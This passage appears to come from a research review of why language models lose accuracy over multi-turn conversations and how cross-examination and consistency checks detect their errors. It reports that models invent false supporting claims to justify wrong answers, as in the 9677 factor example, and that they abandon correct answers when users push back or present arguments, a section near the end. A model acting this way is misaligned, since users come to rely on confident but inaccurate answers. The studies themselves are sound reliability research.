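Part of the difficulty is working out what the user currently wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request, it was right 98 per cent of the time after two new details but only 82 per cent after two switches. But knowing the request isn't always enough. After switches, restating the correct request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65 to 75 per cent, still below the 80 per cent it achieved with a single message.

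### Missing information, rewording and earlier answers

A model may score low in a sharded conversation because it answered before it had all the information, because the shards are harder to understand than the original wording, or because its earlier replies misled it.

Rewording explains little of the loss in the original experiment. In the Concat condition, models received all the reworded shards in one turn and kept 95 per cent of their single-message performance.

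It matters much more when a system has to search for documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on 750 sharded multi-hop questions, with seven search methods and with no search, in 1.5 million conversations. With search, the average F1 fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7 per cent, even when the search used all of the user's messages so far. Systems using BM25, a method that matches keywords, lost 11.7 points from rewording alone. They regained 5.2 points when the shards arrived one at a time, because each turn let them search again. HippoRAG, which first has a language model pick out the names in a question, lost only 1.4 points from rewording but another 3.4 when the shards were spread over several turns.

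Handa and Azad found that even when models had retrieved every passage they needed in both the full and sharded conversations, the sharded ones scored 11.6 points lower. The loss varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest scorer, lost 5.4 points on average, while Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized model from Google, lost only 0.7. Conversation therefore does not have to cause a large drop, although Gemma's scores did vary nearly twice as much from run to run.

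Missing information cannot explain the loss that remains after a recap. The last message in Recap contains everything in Concat and also states that the assistant's earlier answers were wrong. Yet GPT-4o scored 91 when given only the list of shards and 77 when the same information followed a sharded conversation. Something in the earlier conversation must cause the drop, most likely the model's own replies.

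*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives an example from programming. A user asks a model to replace UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, with a similar one called t-SNE. The model introduces a bug by carrying over a distance setting from the UMAP code when its earlier reply is in the context, but writes correct code when that reply is left out.

To measure this kind of influence, Li and colleagues took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 51 per cent of the failures into passes and 15 per cent of the passes into failures. Function calling improved by 22 points, while coding got worse by 13, perhaps because the deleted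 replies contained useful code. The gains did not come from shortening the context, since padding the replacements to the length of the original replies gave almost exactly the same improvement in a subset of conversations.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. That probably overstates how often a single reply was to blame, since each conversation got about six attempts and the results were not fully repeatable. When they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, 28 per cent did not give the same kind of result all three times. A direct test of self-conditioning would insert a known error into the history, which none of these edits did.

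### Removing the earlier answers

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) shows that deleting a model's earlier replies to keep them from doing harm works in some conversations but fails badly in others. It can work in a sharded task, where the user's messages contain everything the model needs. In a test of customer support with software tools, every model scored zero when the software deleted the assistant's side of the conversation, because the results of the tool calls appeared only there.

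In the paper's own method, a separate analyser model writes a description of what the user has asked for, based only on the user's messages, then compares the assistant's work with it. If the analyser finds a problem, the software rebuilds the context around the description. On sharded coding tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 16 to 64 per cent. The researchers chose these tasks for their difficulty, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. In the tool-use test, the method did no better than leaving the conversation unchanged.

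When the analyser could see the assistant's replies while working out what the user wanted, accuracy on two of three tasks fell below what the model achieved with no help. Telling the analyser to ignore the replies did not bring accuracy back to that level. An examiner may therefore do better if it interprets the task before reading the respondent's reasoning.

Training can also reduce the problem. *MAIGO* (2026) trains a model to reply mid-conversation as it would if its earlier replies were not there, and reports a substantially smaller gap between full and sharded tasks.

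### Follow-up questions from patients

Accuracy can fall over a conversation even if earlier answers don't cause the decline. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients' questions. They gave five models the patients' messages from 238 exchanges, one at a time, and had GPT-4o score each reply against the physician's. GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on the opening question, 64 on the first follow-up and 59 on the second. It gave a wrong answer 39 per cent of the time after a wrong one, but only 6 per cent after a fully correct one.

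Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline comes from harder questions rather than from errors spreading from turn to turn. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' answers, GPT-5's score on the second follow-up fell further, to 50. Of the five models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved significantly, by less than four points. The runs of wrong answers could have a similar explanation, since some patients' problems are hard from beginning to end.

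The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's 386, so the replacement also removed much material that the model might have used. The result is still strong evidence that not every decline over a conversation is a build-up of errors. Sharding avoids this particular misreading because the task stays the same.

### New code that breaks old code

Users often ask a model to add to code that already works. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six models 542 small Python tasks, each followed by seven requests, such as checking for invalid input, accepting numbers written as text, storing results for reuse and turning the function into a class. They ran the original tests again after every turn. Over the eight turns, between 40 and 73 per cent of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked before, depending on the model.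 GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90 to 72 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 76 to 32 per cent.

Ma and colleagues examined 384 failures and attributed 56 per cent to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and 21 per cent to lost context. The most common fault was a new safety check that rejected input the program was supposed to accept. Repeating the earlier requirements did not help every model. All the models improved when the old tests were run after each turn and, if the new code passed fewer of them, the model was given the last working version and one more try. This method raised DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate from 76 to 88 per cent.

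That result is close to a best case for a checker, because the same tests triggered the retry and decided the score. Most of the six models are now old. Ma and colleagues also did not try all eight requests in a single message, so some of the failures may come from requests that are hard to combine whether they are sent together or over several turns.

### What a simulated user can show

A simulated user lets researchers run the same task ten times in several forms, which would be very expensive with people. The simulation seems to work as intended. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of conversations and found that the simulator's errors affected the validity of only about 2 per cent of them.

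The experiment cannot show how often real conversations fail. The instructions for the simulated user describe someone lazy who gives short replies, volunteers little and never asks a question. A real person would probably have objected to the chocolate croissant. Laban and colleagues believe that their experiment understates the problem, because real users may misunderstand a term, give up or never supply a necessary detail. That is plausible, but real users can also notice and correct mistakes, so the experiment could instead overstate the problem.

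The other designs have related limits. Tack and colleagues mostly used messages written in advance, so a model that asked a sensible question got no reply to it. Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed when they changed the assistant's, which leaves out any effect the change would have had on the user's next message. The patients on Reddit were real, but they were responding to physicians, not to the models. Simulated users who only supply information never dispute a correct answer, so these experiments cannot measure how easily a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it.

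There is better evidence that people give instructions in pieces. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34 per cent of the time.

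## Experiments that put a model's own errors in its context

To test whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes, an experimenter has to know which of its earlier statements were wrong. Zhang, Press and colleagues made this easy in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) by choosing questions on which a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it.

### Snowballing

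In one set of questions, models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, so any factors a model gave to justify answering no were false. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The other two sets were about whether a US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The correct answer to every question in these two sets was no.

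ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began their answers to the questions about primes and flights with "yes" or "no". These questions take more steps of work than a model can do while computing a single token, so that first word was often a wrong guess. GPT-4 was right on only 17 per cent of the questions and ChatGPT on 40 per cent. When the guess was wrong, the model used the rest of its answer to justify it. In new sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 87 per cent. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing. The right reply in the new sessions was nearly always "no", so the recognition rates don't show how many true claims the models would also have rejected.

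When asked to think step by step, the models gave their reasoning before their answer. Their error rate fell to zero on questions about senators, 10 per cent or less on primes, and 30 per cent or less on flights, but a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to more mistakes.

Unsupported claims still come in runs in long factual texts, at least in those from small open models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the factor was 1.71. However, the larger model made fewer unsupported claims in both cases. The rate fell from 74 to 29 per cent after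 a supported claim, and from about 80 to about 50 per cent after an unsupported one. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading.

Semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, was about 30 per cent lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a run of them. A checker that relies on signs of uncertainty will therefore tend to miss the later false claims.

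Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that hallucinations also become more common in later turns of a conversation, and attribute this to earlier errors spreading. However, another model wrote each follow-up question based on the conversation so far, so the later questions may have been harder.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues avoided that problem by making every turn equally difficult. The model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up the word's number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If the user first names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the replies should be 88 and 57. The user chooses the words and the prompt contains the numbers, so the task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and any failure is in carrying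 out simple instructions many times in a row.

Of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5 per cent per turn would give the same result under the *p*ᵗ formula, but accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The score counts a turn as right if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall was not just old errors carried forward.

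A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because the context gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two causes, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier replies with totals that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any drop since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy drops further as the share of errors rises, the errors must be the cause, because the length stays the same.

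Both effects appeared. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger model size therefore did not eliminate this second effect, called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it occurs because models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

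They also tried three remedies. Prompting the model to check its previous total at every turn helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context and performance collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the same prompt and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. A majority vote over several replies helped only slightly. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked best, but it suits this task unusually well because the latest total summarises everything before it.

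The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20 per cent of those in GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 per cent in WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. An agent that repeats an unsuccessful search may be doing so because of its history, or because it cannot find a better approach.

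The thinking versions of Qwen3 did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Writing out reasoning doesn't explain this by itself, because Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps still self-conditioned. However, the software removed the Qwen3 models' earlier reasoning from the history but left the Gemma3 models' reasoning in. The Qwen3 models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely text. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

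In another test, a single message contained all the words to add up. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 of them with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. The test measures how much work a model can do in one reply, but not how it responds to its own earlier replies.

### Carrying an old error forward

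Self-conditioning makes new errors more likely. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured a separate effect, whether a model carries an old error forward. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers.

The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. Each later step was correct by the measure that Sinha and colleagues use, since the model still added one, but every later count was wrong. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

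Irrelevant text placed before each message also made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, with no clear effect on how the model handled individual records. In shorter runs of 200 steps, the irrelevant text caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, and in none when an exact reminder of the count came with it every time. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, and the count later went wrong again in 4 of those. An examiner may therefore have to repeat a correction for as long as the wrong value stays in the respondent's history. The reminders also relied on the true count, which an examiner often doesn't have.

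How much a model's own earlier replies affect its performance can depend on its instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in simulated radio exchanges, with either their own earlier replies or correct ones in the context. Under three light prompts, which replies they saw made no noticeable difference to the main score. Under a prompt with too many rules, models started replying with bare acknowledgements, and each one made the next more likely. Replacing their earlier replies with correct ones restored their performance.

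### How long a first error lasts

In *TurnBench-MS* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models on a code-breaking game. The player must find a three-digit code by proposing codes to several "verifiers". Each verifier checks one hidden rule, such as whether two digits are equal, and answers pass or fail. Because the rules are recorded, software can check a model's conclusion about each verifier against them and track a wrong conclusion from round to round.

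Most first errors were still uncorrected when the model submitted its code: 53 per cent for o4-mini, 92 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 93 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, all thinking models. Gemini won 13 per cent of the games in which an error persisted and 95 per cent of the others. In most of its uncorrected cases, Gemini never stated another conclusion about the verifier concerned and did not defend its mistake, so a question from an examiner might have been enough to make it reconsider.

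When models did state a new conclusion in the next round, it was wrong 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Among those still wrong after several rounds, the rate approached 100 per cent by the fifth. Zhang, Wang and colleagues interpret this as models becoming locked into their errors. But models correct the easy errors first, so the rise may only reflect the difficulty of the errors that remain, as with METR's success curves. The game also has no version with the wrong conclusion removed from the history, so it cannot show how often a model would have got the rule wrong anyway.

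### Why thinking models can still go wrong

Thinking models passed the running-total test, but o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than other models when Laban and colleagues spread a task over several turns. The tests differ in what the earlier replies contain. A wrong total gives the model no argument to follow, and a thinking model can add up the numbers again. When a task is spread over several turns, an early reply may be a whole program or solution built on guesses about details the user has not yet given. Thinking longer cannot supply those details, and the attempted solution stays in the context even if the software removes the hidden reasoning behind it.

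Full wrong solutions do mislead thinking models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows average percentage accuracy on problems from four mathematics competitions.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
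| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | 21 |

Qwen3-32B dropped 16 points with wrong solutions in its context, although the thinking versions of models in its family ignored wrong totals. This suggests that a model can resist wrong numbers and still be misled by wrong reasoning. The strongest models lost little, but the wrong solutions came from open models, and GPT-5 may reject a weaker model's mistakes more easily than its own.

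On most of the tests, telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the new attempts were still closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made without seeing it. A model can apparently reject an answer and still follow the approach that led to it.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that even irrelevant text in the context led thinking models to reason more briefly and start fewer checks of their own work. Telling the models to check everything again narrowed the gap in accuracy between contexts with and without the extra text, but the checks worked better without it.

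### Asking a model to correct itself

Early claims that models could correct their own reasoning depended on access to the right answer, which a real user would not have. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some experimenters had used that answer to decide when to stop revising. This raised GPT-3.5's score on school maths problems from 76 to 84 per cent, but it also guaranteed that the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

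Without it, every model they tested did worse. Two rounds of review and revision lowered GPT-4's score on the maths problems from 95.5 to 89 per cent. GPT-3.5 fell from 76 to 42 per cent on common-sense questions with several plausible options, perhaps because asking it to review its answer encouraged it to pick a different one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right.

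Later work shows that part of the problem is who appears to have made the mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The "blind spot" is the share of its ability to correct an error that a model loses when the error is its own:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

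A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its accuracy falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error, but 28 per cent after its own, has a blind spot of 65 per cent, which was about the average for 14 open models answering without thinking. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not start to. Tsui traces this to training data. Typical example answers contain no corrections, while those written by thinking models contain many words such as "wait" and "however". Training on 5,306 examples of corrections cut the blind spot by 76 per cent.

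Those errors were planted, and the model could recognise most of them. Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected only 4 to 11 per cent of them. This is probably the better guide to what a change of role achieves in practice, at least for models without thinking.

Larger models can correct their own errors without outside help if the method limits when they change an answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that divides the reasoning into separate thoughts, has the model look for the faulty one, and returns to the original answer if confidence is low. The method gave consistent gains in models with 14 to 120 billion parameters, but models with 3 to 8 billion often did best with no correction.

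### A reviewer with a fresh context

If a model's own history causes some of its errors, a reviewer that never sees that history should do better. The direct evidence is modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had the same model review them. Reviews in a new session had an F1 of 28.6 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for reviews in the session that produced the work, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper had reported a clear advantage for the new session, but it disappeared when Song averaged all the runs and excluded one with unreliable records. A second review in the original session had an F1 of 21.7 per cent, significantly worse than a review in a new session.

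A different model may add more than a fresh session does. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song combined the findings of pairs of reviews. Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from pairing different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

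A fresh context cannot remove mistakes that come from what the model learned in training. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) sampled 24 independent answers to each problem from two small models. On a set of maths problems, 46 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On one set of programming problems the figure was 77 to 78 per cent, but different programs counted as the same error if they failed the tests in the same way.

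How well cross-examination works depends on what each party sees, as well as on the use of a second role. The examiner may need to see the respondent's reasoning to find the flaw. If all the questions come in one conversation, the respondent can keep building on a false claim, as Qwen3-8B did with the wrong count, and give the examiner no contradiction to find. Asking each question in a separate session keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. This would have exposed the false factors of 9677, but it cannot expose a false answer that the model gives every time.

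## Testing factual claims by cross-examination

A false claim often conflicts with other things the same model will say when questioned. Cohen and colleagues built *LM vs LM* on this premise, which Zhao and colleagues later used in their travel-booking system. The examiner in *LM vs LM* has no documents or search engine, so it has to judge the claim from the respondent's answers and what it learned in its own training.

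### One claim under examination

The respondent first phrases its answer to a factual question as a claim. The software gives this claim to the examiner and prompts it to write short questions that would help verify it. (The prompt for GPT-3 instead asked for questions that would prove the claim wrong.) The software passes these questions to the respondent one at a time, returns the answers, and asks the examiner whether it has any follow-up questions. This repeats until the examiner answers no, or for at most five turns. The software then asks the examiner for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" and counts any other reply as a rejection of the claim. Between 9 and 15 per cent of examinations ended without a clear verdict and were therefore counted as rejections.

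In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner first asks who the Greek god of marriage is, what Zeus's wife is called, whether Hera is associated with marriage, and whether other gods are. The respondent now names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage. It also says that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, and that Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia have some connection with marriage. When the examiner asks for more about Hymenaeus, the respondent confirms that he is considered the god of marriage, and the examiner rejects the claim.

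The examiner exposed the contradiction mainly through the first question, which only repeated the question that had produced the false claim. Asking the original question a second time might have exposed it just as well. The answer to the third question, "Hera is the goddess of marriage," could easily have misled the examiner because it sounds like support for the claim.

### Results on 2023 models

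Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-3 each cross-examine its own claims, and had ChatGPT cross-examine LLaMA-7B, a small open model. All three models date from 2023 or earlier. The claims came from 1,000 questions in each of four collections: LAMA (facts as sentences to complete), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (real search queries) and PopQA (facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure).

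The table gives percentages for ChatGPT's claims on TriviaQA, about 23 per cent of which were false. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether it is sure | 79.9 | 17.9 | 29.2 |
| Tell it to answer "I don't know" if unsure | 48.7 | 66.5 | 56.2 |
| Examination without follow-up questions | 82.3 | 69.7 | 75.5 |
| One full examination | 82.8 | 71.6 | 76.8 |
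| Majority verdict of three examinations | 84.5 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Reject every claim | 22.8 | 100 | 37.1 |

When ChatGPT was only asked whether it was sure, it said it was sure of more than four in five of its false claims. Cross-examination found most of them without losing precision. With three examinations, the share of false claims among those accepted fell from 23 per cent to about 6 per cent, though the examiner also rejected about 4 per cent of the true claims. On PopQA, the share fell from 54 to 18 per cent, but the examiner rejected 15 per cent of the true claims.

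The F1 scores look weaker where most claims are false. LLaMA-7B got three quarters of the PopQA questions wrong, so an examiner that rejected every claim would have had an F1 of 86. Three examinations by ChatGPT scored 82.5. The examinations were still more useful, since about half of the accepted claims were true, compared with a quarter of all the claims.

Two other baselines were available for GPT-3. One used the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, with a cut-off tuned on training data. The other showed the model examples of questions it should decline. Neither reached an F1 above 65 on any collection, while three examinations scored between 76 and 79.

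Cohen and colleagues also conclude that follow-up questions are important, but most of the gain they report seems to come from examining the claim several times. Removing follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions from 78 to 68, but the 78 was for a majority verdict over three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. Across the four collections, follow-ups added 0.2 to 3.9 points to a single GPT-3 examination. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because the three examinations differed only because the software sampled the follow-up questions at random.

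The examiners were better at catching false claims that a model had made up on request than at catching genuine mistakes. With three examinations, ChatGPT rejected 87 to 99 per cent of the invented claims but only 76 to 84 per cent of its own genuine mistakes. One invented claim put the French town of Fontenay in Antarctica. A model that writes a false claim on instruction can usually still give the right answer when questioned, so it is likely to contradict the claim. Tsui found a similar gap between planted errors and errors that models had made themselves.

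Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations, half of which had reached the wrong verdict. The examiners usually asked six or seven questions. Some reworded the claim, some asked about things that had to be true if the claim was, and some asked for evidence. ChatGPT broke the claim into smaller questions in about 75 per cent of its examinations, and GPT-3 in only 10 per cent. This may be why ChatGPT was the better examiner. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the respondent had also given false answers to its questions. One respondent claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked for the number of corners, it again answered eight, and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges at each, but both of the respondent's figures fit a cube, so they are consistent with each other.

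### Checks without an examiner

If inconsistency is the signal, a program can look for it without anyone asking clever questions. It can run the same question many times in separate sessions and compare the answers. The difficulty is that answers with different words can mean the same thing. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* describes the solution of Jannik Kossen and colleagues, in which a second model groups the answers by meaning before the program computes their semantic entropy:

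$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}p_c\log_2 p_c$$

Here *p*ᶜ is the share of answers in meaning group *c*. If a model answers three times, in different words, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and once that it is in Rome, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If all four answers name the same city, the entropy is zero, even if that city is Rome. Kossen and colleagues intended the method only for confabulations, their term for arbitrary errors that come from the randomness of generation. The method distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 10 per cent more accurately than earlier methods, such as having a model check its own work.

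Cohen and colleagues did not compare their examiner with repeated sampling, so their results can't show whether questioning finds more errors than the same number of fresh answers to the original question would.

The additional answers can also come from different models. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) reword the question in several ways and send the versions to several models. A judge model then compares every sentence of the original answer with every new answer and labels each pair as accurate (0), neutral (0.5) or contradictory (1). Each sentence's score is a weighted average of its labels, and the system flags sentences with high scores.

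They tested it on FELM, a collection of 847 questions with answers in which people had marked the errors. For whole answers, their system had an F1 of 65.1, compared with 62.0 for SelfCheckGPT, an established method that samples one model repeatedly. Their system's F1 fell to 62.0 when all the new answers came from a single model, so using other models added about three points. Even with the other models, the system missed nearly half of the answers that contained errors, and more than half of the sentences it flagged contained no errors.

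### Questions about explanations

A model's explanation of an answer gives an examiner more to question than the answer alone. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) generates follow-up questions from explanations. Software breaks the original question and the explanation into triples of subject, verb and object, then looks for triples that connect. A language model turns each connection into a yes-or-no question, and the software works out which reply would be consistent with the explanation.

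In their example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. The question is who is giving. The respondent answers that it is the Sikh guest, but explains that the Jewish guest is giving by donating items and the Sikh guest is giving information. The software then generates a question about whether "the Jewish person was donating items" implies "donating items is giving items". A yes would be consistent with the explanation but hard to reconcile with the answer.

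Three people rated each question. The best version of the system got top marks in 45.0 per cent of attempts (18 of 40), against 38.3 per cent (23 of 60) for the best version that left everything to a language model. The first version failed to produce a usable question in 30.0 per cent of attempts, against 6.7 per cent for the second. Villa and colleagues still prefer the first because software can discard a missing question automatically, whereas a poor one goes through to the respondent. Among the usable questions, 64 per cent of the first version's got top marks, against 41 per cent of the second's. All these figures come from only 20 starting questions, and the raters judged whether a question had the potential to reveal a contradiction, which is easier than revealing one.

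A correct answer can also come with an inconsistent explanation. The respondent in the charity dinner example could have picked the right guest and still explained the choice badly.

### Errors that a model repeats

Consistency checks of every kind have trouble detecting self-consistent errors, which are false answers that a model repeats whenever it is asked the same question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for these errors by sampling 15 more answers to each question. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 had the same meaning as the original.

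The table shows the range of AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two collections of questions. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
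| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal signals | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's signals | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy did worse than guessing in several cases. This is expected because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary a little and so are rated more likely to be wrong.

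A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise errors from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads an answer. The probes in the table were trained on one collection of questions and tested on the other. Adding a probe of a second model helped because models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made only 9.6 per cent of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-14B made. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped, but a large one from a different family helped most. The method requires training answers already marked right or wrong, and access to the models' internals, which companies don't usually give customers. Tan and colleagues did not try having the second model ask questions, so it is plausible but untested that a second model would help in cross-examination too.

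Increasing model size doesn't seem to fix the problem of self-consistent errors. As models got larger, their number stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the number of ordinary errors fell sharply. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

Written reasoning has a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares two Qwen3 models with thinking turned on and off and nothing else changed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For the larger model on a set of graduate-level science questions, the chance of a match rose from 61 to 74 per cent. Thinking also reduced the share of problems the models usually got wrong, from 37 to 14 per cent on average. The mistakes that remain are harder to detect by comparing a model's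 answers, because they are more likely to match.

The hypothetical 30-turn task from the section on mathematical models shows how much this could matter. There, a checker that caught 80 per cent of errors raised the chance of success from 21 to 74 per cent. Suppose instead that half of the errors are self-consistent and the checker catches only 10 per cent of those, but still 80 per cent of the rest. It then catches 45 per cent overall, and the error rate per turn falls from 5 per cent to 2.75 per cent:

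$$(1-0.05\times0.55)^{30}=0.9725^{30}\approx0.43$$

Success drops to about 43 per cent, even if the checker never spoils a right turn. Better questioning of the same kind would raise it to only 51 per cent, even if the checker caught every ordinary error. If the checker still caught 80 per cent of ordinary errors but also caught half of the self-consistent ones, perhaps by using a second model, success would reach 59 per cent. The one-half and the 10 per cent are illustrative assumptions, and the real proportions will vary by model and task.

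### True answers abandoned under questioning

A respondent can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a true answer because it was questioned. The examiner is checking for contradictions, and this change of answer looks like one.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, they sent eight challenges in random order, such as "Are you sure?", a complaint about feeling misled and a claim that most people disagree. GPT-OSS-120B gave a wrong answer at some point on 5 per cent of the questions it had first got right, GPT-5.1 on 6 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 on 40 per cent and Claude 4.5 on 52 per cent, even though Claude had the highest accuracy before the challenges. Many of the changes were temporary, so an examiner that stopped before the model returned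 to the right answer would have rejected a true claim.

Suggesting a particular wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, while claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall. An examiner that suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking "Isn't it Rome?", may therefore cause the inconsistency it reports.

An argument for the wrong answer can be even more persuasive. In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had models write arguments for wrong options, then showed them to models that had answered correctly, with no sign that a user disagreed. The models abandoned between 17.5 per cent (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 per cent, much more than in the test with eight challenges, but here it had to answer without thinking. Telling a model that the argument was its own work from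 an earlier session raised the share of abandoned answers by an average of 7.1 percentage points. This is a problem for cross-examination, which confronts a respondent with its own statements.

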